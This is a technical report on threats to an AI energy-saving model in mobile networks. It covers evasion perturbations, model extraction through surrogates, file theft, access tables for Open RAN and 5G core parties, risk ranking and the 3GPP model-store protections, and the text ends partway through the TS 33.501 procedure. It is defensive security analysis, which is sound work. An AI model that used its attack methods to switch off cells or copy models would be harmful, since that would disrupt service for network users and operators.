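# Evasion and Theft of AI Models in Mobile Networks: Assessing and Protecting an Energy-Saving Model

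## What an energy-saving model does and how it can be attacked

An energy-saving model uses traffic measurements from a mobile network to select which radio cells to switch on or off. Operators build networks for the busiest hours of the day, so much of the equipment carries little traffic at night, and switching off the right cells saves electricity without anyone noticing. An attacker who can alter the measurements may be able to make the model switch off the wrong cells. One who can access the stored model, or observe its outputs for long enough, may be able to copy it.

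### Cells, load and electricity

A cell is the area that one base station serves on one frequency band. A base station usually runs several cells, often in three sectors that point in different directions. Where traffic is heavy, operators overlap cells. A *coverage cell* keeps every phone in the sector connected, while *capacity cells* on other frequencies add throughput in part of the sector. When a capacity cell goes to sleep, its users move to the coverage cell. Energy-saving schemes of this kind leave the coverage cell on because some users would otherwise have no cell to connect to.

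Engineers commonly express a cell's load as *PRB utilisation*, the share of its physical resource blocks (PRBs) that it assigns to phones. These blocks are small portions of spectrum, which the cell reassigns many times a second. A cell that has 100 blocks and assigns 30 on average has a PRB utilisation of 30%. As utilisation nears 100%, phones have to wait for blocks and everyone's throughput falls.

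Mobile networks, excluding operators' data centres, used 168 terawatt hours of electricity in 2023, or 0.6% of the world's total, according to *True north* (2024), a report by the operators' trade association, GSMA. Most of the energy goes to the radio access network, which consists of base stations and antennas, rather than the core network, which manages subscribers and routes their traffic. GSMA Intelligence's *Energy and Towers Efficiency Benchmark* (2026), which covers 118 networks in 76 countries, puts the radio share at 87%, with 11% for the core and data centres and 2% for everything else. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser figure of more than 70%. The radio share is so large mostly because an operator can run its core from relatively few buildings but needs radio equipment at thousands of sites,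 each of which draws power for amplifiers, processing and cooling even when hardly anyone is connected.

Operators switched off capacity cells to save energy before they used AI to do it. *Specification level requirements*, from the mobile standards body 3GPP, calls this a typical way to save energy, and a more urgent one in 5G because 5G has many more network elements than 4G. 3GPP's *Solutions for energy saving* describes the conventional scheme, in which the operator sets conditions such as permitted hours and load thresholds, and a capacity cell enters its energy-saving state when those conditions hold. According to 3GPP's *Centralized energy saving deactivation*, the management system then collects load measurements from the cells that are still awake, analyses them, and reactivates the sleeping cell if the area needs capacity. Because a sleeping cell carries no traffic and has no load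 to report, the decision to wake it depends on reports from other cells, and false reports from them could keep it asleep.

An AI model replaces the fixed thresholds. It can learn, for instance, that a 35% load at 6 a.m. usually means a rush is coming, but the same load at 11 p.m. does not.

### Where the models sit

Some models run inside the base station. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, allows the operator to train a model in its management system and run it in the base station, with inputs that include measurements and predictions from neighbouring base stations. 3GPP names energy saving as one of the intended uses. The standard covers how base stations exchange data but not the algorithms or the models, and NTT DOCOMO's *Special Articles on 3GPP Release 18 Standardization Activities (1)* confirms that model structure and the handling of the collected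 data depend on how each vendor builds its base station. Two base stations with identical interfaces can therefore contain different models, so assessing one gives little information about the other.

Open RAN puts the models somewhere more visible. It splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, which may come from different vendors, and connects them through open interfaces. It also adds two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs). The fast one hosts applications called *xApps*, which act on the network within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The slow one hosts *rApps*, which work on cycles longer than a second, often minutes or hours. The slow controller also handles model training and updates, and is part of the operator's management platform, the SMO (service management and orchestration). Deciding whether a cell should sleep can take longer than a second,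 so it suits an rApp. Both kinds of application may come from third parties.

The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) hosts AI in the 5G core. 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* divides it into a part that trains models and a part that runs them to produce statistics and predictions. One NWDAF can contain both parts or only one, and if they are separate, the training part has to send the trained model to the other. Another function, the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF), stores analytics data and models. The network functions and management systems that request the NWDAF's analytics decide what to do with them. The NWDAF does not switch cells off itself, so a false load prediction does harm only if another system acts on it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, explains in *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025)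 that the management system also has its own analytics, which can use the NWDAF's output and trace energy-efficiency problems to their cause.

### The example: a power-saving rApp

This report's worked example is a power-saving rApp that Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) built and then attacked in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. Each sector has one coverage cell and two capacity cells. The model takes as input the PRB utilisation of those three cells and of neighbouring cells. It outputs one of six commands, which activate or deactivate capacity cell 1, capacity cell 2 or both. Gajjar and colleagues write that the model can also maintain a cell's present state. None of the six commands is "do nothing", so presumably a cell stays as it is when the command matches its present state.

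The model is a small convolutional neural network with one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and two fully connected layers. The convolutional layer slides short filters along the input to detect local patterns, such as a load that falls for several readings in a row. The pooling layer condenses the filters' output, and the fully connected layers use it to compute a score for each command.

Gajjar and colleagues used measurements from a real city-scale network for training and for testing their attacks. The measurements were taken every 15 minutes over 40 days, giving 3,840 readings per cell. To see the effect on users, they used an emulator, which imitates base stations and phones. They set it up with one base station that had three coverage cells and six capacity cells. Each coverage cell spans about 2 kilometres and overlaps two capacity cells of about 0.3 kilometres each. The emulated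 rApp uses the last 12 readings from each cell, so a sector's own three cells supply 36 numbers, not counting any from neighbouring cells.

The rApp first requests data through the SMO, which passes the request to the base station over a management interface called O1. The base station returns its configuration, the state of each cell and the load counters. If the model selects a cell to be put to sleep, the command goes back through the SMO and over O1. The base station then changes the cell's state, and a confirmation returns to the rApp.

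The loads in the next table are invented, but plausible for a residential district. For simplicity, all three cells have the same number of resource blocks, and traffic moves from one to another without loss.

| Time | Coverage cell | Capacity cell 1 | Capacity cell 2 | Sensible command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 22% | 18% | 9% | Deactivate capacity cell 2 |
| 01:00 | 16% | 11% | asleep | Deactivate both |
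| 03:00 | 15% | asleep | asleep | Deactivate both (no change) |
| 18:00 | 44% | 57% | asleep | Activate capacity cell 2 |
| 20:30 | 48% | 66% | 61% | Activate both (no change) |

On the quiet night, total traffic at 23:00 is 49% of what a single cell could carry. The model can safely put one capacity cell to sleep then and the other at 01:00. The coverage cell then takes over the remaining 11%, which raises its load to 27% without its users noticing.

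By 18:00 people are coming home, and the two active cells together carry 101% of one cell's capacity. The load is still rising, so the second capacity cell has to wake before the peak. At 20:30 the three cells together carry 175%. If the model wrongly commands both capacity cells to sleep at that point, the coverage cell has only 100 blocks to meet demand for 175, and about 43% of the demand has to wait or go unserved. Wrongly keeping both capacity cells awake at 03:00 wastes electricity but doesn't affect users. An attacker who wants to disrupt service would therefore gain most from a "deactivate both" command during the busy hours.

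Other energy-saving models forecast traffic or energy demand, as Losada and colleagues describe, so that the network can act in advance. Still others use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a reward, such as one that rises with energy saved and falls with lost throughput. Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, call it the preferred method for machine learning in Open RAN. The design affects how to test for attacks. A forecaster's output is a number, so a tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. If a reinforcement learning model keeps learning in service, a false input can also affect its later decisions.

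### Evasion, file theft and extraction

*Evasion* means altering a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. The model itself stays as it was. Write f for the model, x for a true set of load readings and δ for the change the attacker makes. The attack succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the change to ε, the *perturbation budget*. If readings run from 0 to 1 and the tester measures size by the largest single change, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker move each reading by up to five percentage points. Without a budget the test would mean little, because almost any sensible model will put the network to sleep if an attacker can set every reading to zero. With a small budget, the test shows whether changes that look like ordinary fluctuation can mislead the model.

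In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants f(x + δ) to equal one chosen command, such as "deactivate both", not just any wrong one. A *universal perturbation* is a single fixed δ that causes errors when added to many different inputs, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it at any hour and on any number of cells.

*Exfiltration* is any theft of a model, and there are two ways to do it. One is *file theft*, which means taking the model itself, for instance from a repository or while it is being transferred between training and use. The thief gets an exact copy, including the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

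*Extraction* means copying a model using its inputs and outputs. The attacker collects many pairs of load readings and resulting commands, then trains a new model, the *surrogate*, to give the same command for the same readings. *Agreement* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same output. Gajjar and colleagues call this cloning accuracy.

An attacker can extract a model without querying it. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an adversary who queries the model repeatedly. *Input threats*, a guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, also includes intercepting inputs and outputs or collecting them from logs. This wider description fits an energy-saving model better, because the model produces outputs around the clock in normal operation. Anyone who can see the load counters and the cells'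 states can build a training set without sending a query, so a limit on the number of queries would not stop them.

An attacker who wants to fool an energy-saving model needs a surrogate that agrees with it on ordinary city traffic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research showing that exact extraction of a model is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive to obtain. These results do not rule out a useful surrogate, because matching the model on ordinary traffic is much easier than matching it on every conceivable input.

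### Poisoning, personal data and the trouble with names

*Poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from. An attacker might add false records to the training set so that the model treats a certain busy-hour pattern as a quiet night. The model then makes errors even on accurate inputs until someone retrains it on clean data. In evasion, the attacker feeds false inputs to a soundly trained model, and the errors last only as long as those inputs do.

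If an operator stores today's load counters and retrains the model on them next month, one false reading can be evasion now and poisoning later. Gajjar and colleagues also mix the two terms at one point, describing their own evasion attacks as data poisoning "via inference data access". A reader can usually tell which attack a writer means by checking whether the false data reached the model during training or during use.

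Attacks that infer personal data target the model's training data and do not require a working copy of the model. In *membership inference*, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. In *data reconstruction*, the attacker recovers the content of records. The example model offers little to this kind of attacker because it trains on cell-level totals, with no record for any one subscriber. A core-network model that predicts where individual phones will move would offer more. Defenses against inference and extraction are not interchangeable. As NIST points out, differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model reveals about any single training record, gives no guarantee against extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

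However, many documents put extraction and personal-data attacks under one heading. NIST files model extraction under "privacy" and explains that researchers in this field use the word where traditional security would say "confidentiality". ETSI adopts NIST's terms for telecoms, but its definition of a privacy *attack* mentions only the information a model was trained on, while its definition of privacy compromise as an attacker's *goal* also includes the model's characteristics. An operator who reads "privacy" in such a document and passes the matter only to the data-protection team may leave no one responsible for protecting the model. Theft of the model file can also be overlooked, because NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

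The term "exfiltration" is even more ambiguous. OWASP uses "model exfiltration" only for copying a model through its inputs and outputs, and calls theft of the model file a "direct model leak". MITRE's ATLAS is inconsistent. It lists extraction as a form of *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, but its entry for *AI Intellectual Property Theft* refers to a model stolen "via Exfiltration or via Extract AI Model", which suggests that exfiltration means only theft of the file. A contract or security requirement that forbids "model exfiltration" should therefore specify that it covers both stealing the file and copying the model through its inputs and outputs.

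### What the attacker knows

Security researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, its settings and, in NIST's definition, its training data. With *black-box* access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only submit or observe inputs and see the outputs. *Grey-box* access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

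A black-box attacker can still be powerful. The attacker Gajjar and colleagues assume does not know the rApp's architecture, but sees the real load data and the model's final commands, and in some cases can also write to the data. Who has that much access in a real network depends on the operator's permissions. White-box tests are useful even where no outsider could plausibly get white-box access, because they show the worst case against which to judge a protection.

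The categories can also be stages of a single attack. File theft gives white-box access to the model, though not necessarily to its training data. Extraction gives nearly white-box access, since the attacker knows everything about the surrogate, and NIST notes that it is often a step toward other attacks. Gajjar and colleagues first train a surrogate on observed inputs and commands, then use its internals to compute a perturbation, which they apply to the readings that the original model receives.

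## Working out who can reach the model

Extraction requires reading an energy-saving model's inputs and seeing its outputs, evasion requires changing its inputs, and file theft requires reaching the model file. An assessor can therefore list every party with access to the network and note which of these things each one can do.

### The access table

The table below shows who can reach the power-saving rApp that Gajjar and colleagues built. Its entries hold if nobody has broken in and everyone has the permissions their job usually requires. The neighbouring cell's operator is a separate company that runs cells next to the network operator's own, perhaps in a stadium or a shopping centre, and sends the network operator load reports. It is included because the model takes as input the PRB utilisation of neighbouring cells as well as its own sector's.

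| Party | Read inputs | Change inputs | See outputs | Reach the model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone user | No | Slightly, by using more data | Partly, when a nearby cell goes on or off | No |
| Neighbouring cell's operator | Its own cells' load only | Yes, for its own cells | Partly, when a nearby cell goes on or off | No |
| Third-party rApp | Yes, if it may read load counters | Only with write access, or if it processes data for other rApps | Yes, if it may read cell states | No, unless it escapes its container |
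| Outside consumer of analytics | Partly, as summaries or predictions | No, unless it also supplies data | Partly, if the analytics reflect cell states | No |
| Vendor's maintenance engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A container is an isolated software environment in which an application runs. Whoever administers the containers, or the hardware under them, can usually see inside all of them. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) drew up a similar list for Open RAN in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*. In their list, container and hardware providers have the widest access of any party. They can reach the training data, the model's settings and its full scores, wherever in the network the model runs.

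Habler and colleagues put phones at the other end of their list. They assume that a phone can manipulate the data it sends and can observe the model's decisions, because those decisions affect it. This gives a phone's user little access to an energy-saving model. The user may notice that a cell has gone to sleep, but does not know the load readings that led to the decision, and an attacker needs both the readings and the decisions to extract the model.

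One entry in the paper's list needs correcting before anyone reuses it. According to the text, an outside company that supplies data or models has full control over the training set, the training process and the model, but the summary table lists the same company as having no more access than a phone. An assessor who copied only the table would badly underestimate a model supplier's access.

The maintenance engineer's row is based on *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis written in collaboration with the equipment maker Nokia. Kumar sorts possible attackers into six groups. The vendor's developers can alter the model and its source code but don't handle live data. The operator's staff and contractors can alter the data and see the model's inputs and outputs, but can't alter the model. Only the maintenance team can do all of these things, although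 Kumar credits it with only partial knowledge of how the model works.

"Yes, if" is the most useful kind of answer in such a table, provided it names a condition that somebody can check, such as whether an rApp's permissions let it write to the load database. The assessor should also read each row as covering anyone who takes over that party's account or software. Habler and colleagues make this point about insiders generally, noting that a supplier can give somebody else a way in without intending any harm. Parties can also pool their access. A neighbouring operator that can send false load reports, working with an rApp vendor that can read the real ones, has most of what an evasion attack requires.

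### Closed base stations

Much research on extraction and evasion assumes an AI service that customers can query over the internet. In slides for an April 2026 workshop, Buse Atli objects that a closed base station has no prediction interface, so outsiders can't submit an input and receive the model's answer. They also can't query the model repeatedly to compare the effects of small changes, as many attacks require. Any inputs they send must comply with the mobile protocols, so a phone can't send the model an arbitrary list of numbers.

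This objection is especially strong for an energy-saving model when the attackers are phone users. The base station counts its resource blocks itself. A phone user can raise the count by downloading something large, but can't hide everyone else's traffic. In the residential example from the previous section, a few busy phones might wake a capacity cell at 03:00 and waste some electricity, but they could not make the 20:30 peak look like a quiet night. They could cause a harmful shutdown only if the model had learned some odd pattern in which extra traffic leads to a "deactivate" command.

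Kumar reaches a similar conclusion from a case study of a closed base station whose model uses measurements from phones. Kumar excludes evasion attacks that depend on seeing the model's scores or decisions, because outsiders can't see either. However, Kumar assumes that the base station and its data links are secure. Even then, outsiders have a few options, such as overwhelming the system with fake phones or tampering with an open-source library that the model depends on.

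Insiders have more access. Kumar calls it *passive query access* when someone never submits anything to the model but can see its inputs and outputs. Atli's point about repeated queries does not apply to this person, because they can train a clone from the decisions the model makes in normal operation.

The protocol argument also has a gap, because a message can comply with the protocol and still be false. If a neighbouring base station reports a load of 20% when the true figure is 70%, the message is still valid. 3GPP's design lets a model in one base station use measurements from its neighbours, so a fake neighbour, or a real one that misreports its measurements, could deliver false inputs to a closed base station without needing a prediction interface.

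An evasion attack does not always require queries, either. Habler and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker trains a surrogate on similar data from elsewhere, finds inputs that fool it, and uses them against the target, since models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Network traffic follows a similar daily pattern in many cities, so suitable data may not be hard to find. The attacker would still need a way to get the false readings to the model.

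### Applications on an Open RAN controller

Gajjar and colleagues assume a different attacker, one already on the controller as an application. It got there through a compromised supplier, a badly configured policy or a forged certificate. They call this an internal adversary, although the people behind it may never have worked for the operator.

On the fast controller, applications exchange data through a common store called the Shared Data Layer. A malicious xApp with legitimate access to the store can read the measurements that other applications use. If its permissions are too broad, it can also read their decisions and write altered measurements back. The energy-saving model runs on the slow controller, where performance data collected by the management platform plays a similar role. Gajjar and colleagues describe two ways for an rApp to tamper with that data. It might get into a database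 still protected by a default password. Or it might be assigned to clean and aggregate load data for other rApps, in which case it can alter the figures without breaking in.

A permissions review could easily miss that second possibility because the rApp needs write access to do its work.

Their external adversaries have no application on the controller. Some are customers of Y1, an interface through which the fast controller supplies radio analytics to authorised outsiders. Others supply data from outside the network for rApps to use, or intercept traffic on the O1 management interface. Gajjar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an authenticated Y1 customer passed analytics to a radio jammer, which could then transmit only when jamming would do the most damage. The jammer did not attack a model, but the experiment shows that read access alone can help an attacker.

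The kind of write access also affects what an attacker can do. Miermont (2026), in *Investigating Online Attacks on Mobile Network Forecasters under Temporal Constraints*, notes that an attacker of a live traffic forecaster cannot change readings that have already arrived and does not know future traffic. Each false reading also stays in the model's input for several successive forecasts, so the attacker can't choose the changes independently for each forecast. Miermont reports an attack that significantly reduces a forecaster's accuracy despite these limits.

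If the power-saving rApp's 12 readings per cell arrive 15 minutes apart, an attacker who can alter only new readings needs three hours to replace all 12, while one who can edit the stored history can replace them at once. The assessor should therefore record whether "change inputs" means changing the live feed, the database or both.

### Analytics in the 5G core

In the core, the NWDAF supplies predictions to consumers that the operator has authorised. This is closer to a prediction interface than anything in a closed base station, since a consumer can query it repeatedly. However, the consumer asks about a place or a period, such as the expected load in one district over the next hour, and does not supply the measurements the model uses. A consumer with no other access would see many outputs but few of the inputs, and would struggle to build an accurate surrogate.

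Network functions that consume analytics may also supply the data behind them, so a single compromised function could both feed the model false measurements and watch the effect. An outside company that only buys predictions is in a much weaker position to attack. The assessor should therefore give each consumer its own row and add rows for the three components that handle the model file: the part of the NWDAF that trains models, the part that receives them, and the ADRF, which stores them.

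### Why both arguments can be right

Atli's disagreement with Gajjar and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because they consider different attackers. Atli's outsider has a phone and a radio link, while the attacker in the Open RAN study has software running next to the model. Their conclusions depend on the attacker's position, whether the network is open or closed. A phone user on an Open RAN network still has no prediction interface. A maintenance engineer at a closed base station can see everything that a malicious rApp can, and probably more.

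Extraction depends on whether anyone untrusted can see the model's inputs and outputs together, and evasion on whether anyone untrusted can alter a measurement before the model reads it. Neither can be inferred from the label "open" or "closed" alone. An operator that runs only its own rApps, with read-only permissions, may be about as well protected from outsiders as Atli's base station. A closed base station exposes its model to extraction, in much the way that Gajjar and colleagues describe, if it exports its load counters and cell states to a management system where a contractor's reporting tool reads both.

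File theft depends on neither premise. It depends on who can reach the storage, the transfer link or the running container.

### The 2026 mapping of rApp threats

Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, gives the most detailed account of what a third-party application (rApp) on the slow controller could do. Riggio identifies four routes of attack: malicious code can arrive through the supply chain, an rApp can send harmful policies to the fast controller, an rApp can leak network measurements, and an attacker can use an rApp to reach other rApps and the platform.

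Riggio also distinguishes five kinds of adversary. The hardest to deal with is an honest rApp with too many permissions. It does nothing wrong, so monitoring its behaviour won't help. The danger is that an intruder who compromised it would gain those permissions.

One of Riggio's invented scenarios involves an energy-saving rApp. A national operator runs twelve rApps from eight vendors and, short of time, grants several of them broad access. The energy rApp can read load figures and handover records (which show phones moving between cells) for the whole network. Six months later, an outsider exploits a flaw in the container software and takes over the rApp. The platform delivers new data to it every minute, so the intruder can forward copies without making any unusual requests.

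Riggio examines how this intruder uses the data to track people. But someone inside the energy rApp's container could presumably copy the model too, since it runs there. The attacker, who previously had no row in the access table, now has one with "yes" in every column.

Riggio then tested how much the breadth of permissions matters, using an open-source version of the slow controller and emulated traffic. A rogue rApp tried to reconstruct a pattern of movement between cells. This took 4.7 hours on average with access to all the available measurements, and 14.3 hours with only load figures and handover records. With load figures alone, the rApp did not succeed within the 24-hour test, but this result follows from the set-up. Riggio builds the pattern from handover data, and so treats reconstruction as infeasible under the narrowest permission, which excludes that data.

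The test is even less reassuring for an energy-saving model, because the narrowest permission covers cell-level load, which is the model's input. An operator could limit an rApp to the minimum access that Riggio tested and protect its subscribers' movements well, yet still expose half of what extraction needs. The important question is then whether the rApp can also see cell states.

Riggio found no publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities specific to rApps for two of the four routes, harmful policies and leaked measurements. Riggio attributes this to a lack of research on the slow controller and expects the number to grow. That is plausible, since researchers have studied the fast controller's open-source software for longer. For now, though, the evidence for these two routes comes from analysis and emulation.

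### Who would gain

A rival vendor would gain most from copying the model. Training an energy-saving model takes data from a working network, which a newcomer may not have, and a good surrogate would save much of that effort. The rival may also be well placed to make one, because its own rApp can run on the same controller as the model. Evasion is less attractive to a vendor, although a competitor would soon lose its contract if its product kept switching off the wrong cells.

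A state actor would be more interested in disruption. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of a state-linked group taking control of a power-saving rApp's decisions to force certain cells off. States have the patience for such an operation, and they already target mobile networks. Telecompetitor's *AT&T and Ericsson flag AI/ML threats to mobile networks* cites Salt Typhoon, an attack by nation-state actors, as the kind of threat operators must defend against. A state that wants to eavesdrop, however, has good reason to leave the energy-saving model alone, because cells that fail at rush hour draw engineers' attention.

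If the company that runs neighbouring cells is paid for the traffic it carries, it would profit from the operator's capacity cells sleeping a little too often, because their users would move onto its own cells. It could encourage this by overstating its cells' spare capacity in the reports it already legitimately sends, and each false figure could be small. The steady gain might tempt a company that would never consider sabotage, so a contract that pays by traffic is worth noting beside the company's row in the table.

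Other parties are harder to match to a goal. A disgruntled engineer can have almost any goal, and a cloud administrator may matter mainly as someone an attacker could pay or threaten. Kumar observes that an attacker's goal affects only how likely an attack is, not whether it is possible. The assessor should fill in the access columns before considering motives, because it is easy to overlook a party's access after deciding that the party is harmless.

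### The record of incidents

Gajjar and colleagues, Riggio, Kumar, and Sanon and colleagues report no known case of theft or evasion of an AI model in a live mobile network. They all rely on experiments, emulation or invented scenarios.

Gajjar and colleagues list real breaches of telecom companies, but none was an attack on a model. Hackers took information on nearly 18,000 organisations from the Japanese company NTT Com. Malware at South Korea's SK Telecom led to the leak of 26.96 million user records. A configuration error at Virgin Media O2 in Britain exposed the locations of devices. These cases show that attackers get into telecom companies and that operators misconfigure their systems. An attack on a model would need those conditions, but the cases don't show that anyone has wanted to carry one out.

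The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence of safety. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten, 2025) points out that few operators run such models in live networks. Attackers have therefore had few targets. An attack might also go unnoticed. Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, written with the US operator AT&T, explains that attacks on AI models are difficult to detect because the models change as they train on new data. In Riggio's emulation, a rogue rApp that shifted its policies by 5% of their permitted range stayed below the detection threshold, however long the monitoring window was. An operator that sees poor service in the evening may well blame growing demand and order more equipment.

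### Ranking the risks

With no incidents to count, an assessor has to estimate how probable each attack is. Sanon and colleagues use a simple formula that they take from Edward Raff and colleagues:

risk exposure = probability of the attack × cost if it succeeds.

Suppose phone users have a 20% chance each year of keeping some cells awake unnecessarily, which would waste €5,000 of electricity. The expected loss is €1,000 a year. If a third-party rApp with write access has a 1% chance each year of causing a busy-hour failure that costs €2 million, the expected loss is €20,000 a year. With these invented figures, the rApp deserves attention first even though its attack is less likely, and the remedy may be as simple as removing a permission it doesn't need.

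Sanon and colleagues then sort attacks into four classes. *Realistic* attacks have a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, and justify building a more robust model. *Unrealistic* attacks are unlikely unless someone has been negligent. *Solvable* attacks are practical, but existing safeguards can stop them. *Impractical* attacks would require too much information or computing power.

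For example, they class universal perturbations as realistic because one calculation can disrupt many decisions. They class attacks that estimate the model's behaviour through repeated queries as solvable because the operator can monitor and limit queries.

These labels don't transfer directly to an energy-saving model. Sanon and colleagues classify attack methods rather than attackers, and they give a lot of weight to how much computing a method needs. Several of the methods they call realistic assume white-box access, which only the maintenance engineer and the cloud administrator have from the start, according to the access table. An rApp would first have to train a surrogate. Monitoring queries does not help against an rApp that sends none. The sensible approach is to take each party's probability from the access table and use the four classes only to decide what to do about each attack.

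Habler and colleagues' procedure starts closer to this point. The assessor chooses a deployment and an attacker, ranks the impact of seven threats, and answers questions about the attacker's access and knowledge. Each answer gives a score between 0 and 1. In their example, malicious phones try to mislead a model that assigns users to cells. They rate the impact of evasion as medium because only particular users would get better or worse service than they should. Evasion would deserve a higher rating for an energy-saving model, because one wrong command can affect everyone in a sector.

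Sanon and colleagues repeat a calculation by Raff and colleagues about when a robust model is worth having. If an ordinary model is right 95% of the time and attackers control 1% of its inputs, it will be right on 95% of the remaining 99%, or 94.05% overall. A robust model that scores lower isn't worth using. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and for an energy-saving model a wrong shutdown at the evening peak does far more harm than a cell left on at night.

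## Protecting the model file and controlling access

A thief needs to obtain an energy-saving model's file only once to have an exact copy of the model, so the operator has to protect every place the file is stored. In ordinary use, these include the server that trained the model, a repository, the container that runs it, and backups of all three.

### From training to deletion

| Stage | How someone could take the file | Main control |
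|---|---|---|
| Training | Copy it from the training server, or join a training group that receives it | Give few people access to the server; authorise each member of the group |
| Storage | Read it from the repository or a backup | Encrypt it and keep the key elsewhere; list who may fetch each model |
| Transfer | Intercept it, or use a download address meant for someone else | Encrypt the connection; check the downloader's identity |
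| Use | Read it from the container's files or memory | Isolate containers; restrict administrators |
| Deletion | Recover it from a backup, a cache or a retired container | Delete every copy and destroy the key |

In federated learning, several NWDAFs train one model together without pooling their data, and the participants receive the shared model before training is finished. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023), also known as TR 33.738, warns that the model may leak to an unauthorised participant. Under 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), the security specification for 5G, the NWDAF that leads the training authorises participants to receive the model by choosing them, so an untrustworthy participant would receive the model if chosen.

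The messages that participants exchange during training can also be valuable to attackers. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* (2024) examines *vertical* federated learning, in which participants hold different data about the same phones. It warns that attackers could use unencrypted intermediate results to train their own models.

For the transfer stage, ETSI lists three ways to distribute a telecom model: over the control plane (which carries the network's signalling), over the user plane (which carries subscribers' traffic), or over both. An assessor needs to know which one the operator uses, because each takes the file through different equipment.

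M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), a guide from an anti-abuse industry group, has separate headings for model testing and remote management interfaces. Both are worth adding to an assessment, because engineers may copy a model to a laboratory machine for a test and forget about it, and a remote management login may give access to the server where the model is stored.

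Encryption protects a stored or transmitted file, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the model to run it. Anyone who controls the machine can then read it from memory. Trusted execution environments are designed to prevent this by keeping a program's memory encrypted, even from the machine's administrator. 3GPP's procedure for sharing models does not require them. It ends when the recipient decrypts the file, so the cloud administrator and the maintenance engineer can still access a running model.

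3GPP's *23.501 v20.2.0* lists deletion, along with storage and retrieval, among the services of the ADRF, the 5G core's store for models. Deleting the ADRF's copy does not remove copies that other functions have already downloaded. Destroying the key makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable, but not the decrypted ones.

### Why the core's model store needed new rules

In 3GPP's terms, the *producer* is the function that trains a model and stores it in the ADRF, and *consumers* are the functions that fetch it. Before using another function's service, a consumer requests an access token from the Network Repository Function (NRF), the core's register of network functions. The token is a signed statement of what its holder may do. The function providing the service checks the token before responding.

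These tokens were too coarse to control access to individual models. 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), a draft change to TS 33.501, explains that a basic token grants access to a whole service. An operator can limit a token to particular operations or sets of data, but a consumer that needs one model from the ADRF could use a basic token to fetch any of them.

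3GPP describes the difficulty in Key Issue 3 of its 2023 study. Models and their algorithms are generally proprietary, so only consumers that the producer has approved should be able to read them. But the ADRF cannot tell which consumers the producer has approved for which model. 3GPP adds that the ADRF "cannot be considered as a fully trusted entity", since an intruder who compromised it could read the models and pass them on.

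Approving consumers separately for each model prevents a properly working ADRF from giving a file to the wrong consumer, but an intruder who controls the ADRF can ignore the approvals. Encrypting the file protects it from such an intruder, provided the key is stored outside the ADRF.

### The remedies 3GPP considered

The simplest proposal used existing settings. The producer or the ADRF would list in its NRF profile which individual functions or types of function may retrieve models, and the NRF would refuse tokens to all others. 3GPP's evaluation found that this grants access to models in general and can't limit it to a particular model. If the ADRF responds with an address rather than the model, the check covers the address but not the download.

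Another proposal includes the model's identity in the token. The producer registers the permitted consumers for each model, and the NRF checks this list when a consumer requests a token for that model. The ADRF checks the token and responds with a download address. To download the file, the consumer has to prove its identity again with a signed statement, because a rogue function might otherwise use an address meant for another consumer. The evaluation describes this last check as optional, so implementers could drop it if it made the scheme too complex. Dropping it seems unwise, because the address gives access to the model.

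Two proposals had the producer encrypt the model before storing it. In one, the producer creates two keys for each model, one to encrypt the file and one to reveal any tampering. An approved consumer downloads the encrypted file from the ADRF but requests the keys from the producer, so the ADRF never has both the file and its keys. The producer also sets an expiry time, after which the ADRF removes the file.

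In the other, the producer sends the consumer the key and a "one-time credential", such as a random number, which the ADRF checks before releasing the file. According to a note, the consumer may use this credential several times, despite its name. An operator whose supplier promises one-time access should test whether a second attempt fails.

The study also considered one-time URLs, which stop working after a single download. Someone who later finds a used URL in a log cannot download the file with it, but this does not protect against someone who uses the URL before the intended consumer does.

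The study's conclusions combine several of these ideas. The NRF checks whether a consumer is allowed to have models for a given type of analytics, the producer decides which model the consumer is allowed to have, and the ADRF enforces the producer's decision. In most cases, the producer encrypts the stored model. The conclusions do not include one-time URLs.

### What TS 33.501 now requires

Annex X.10 of 3GPP's TS 33.501 turns the conclusions into a procedure. Leaving out some messages, it works like this:

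1. For each type of analytics, such as load predictions, the producer registers with the NRF a list of vendors that may retrieve its models. Consumers register the identity of their own vendor.
2. The producer encrypts the model and stores it in the ADRF, with or without a list of permitted consumers. If there is no list, only the producer can retrieve the model.
3. A consumer requests a token for one type of analytics. The NRF issues it only if the consumer's vendor is on the producer's list.
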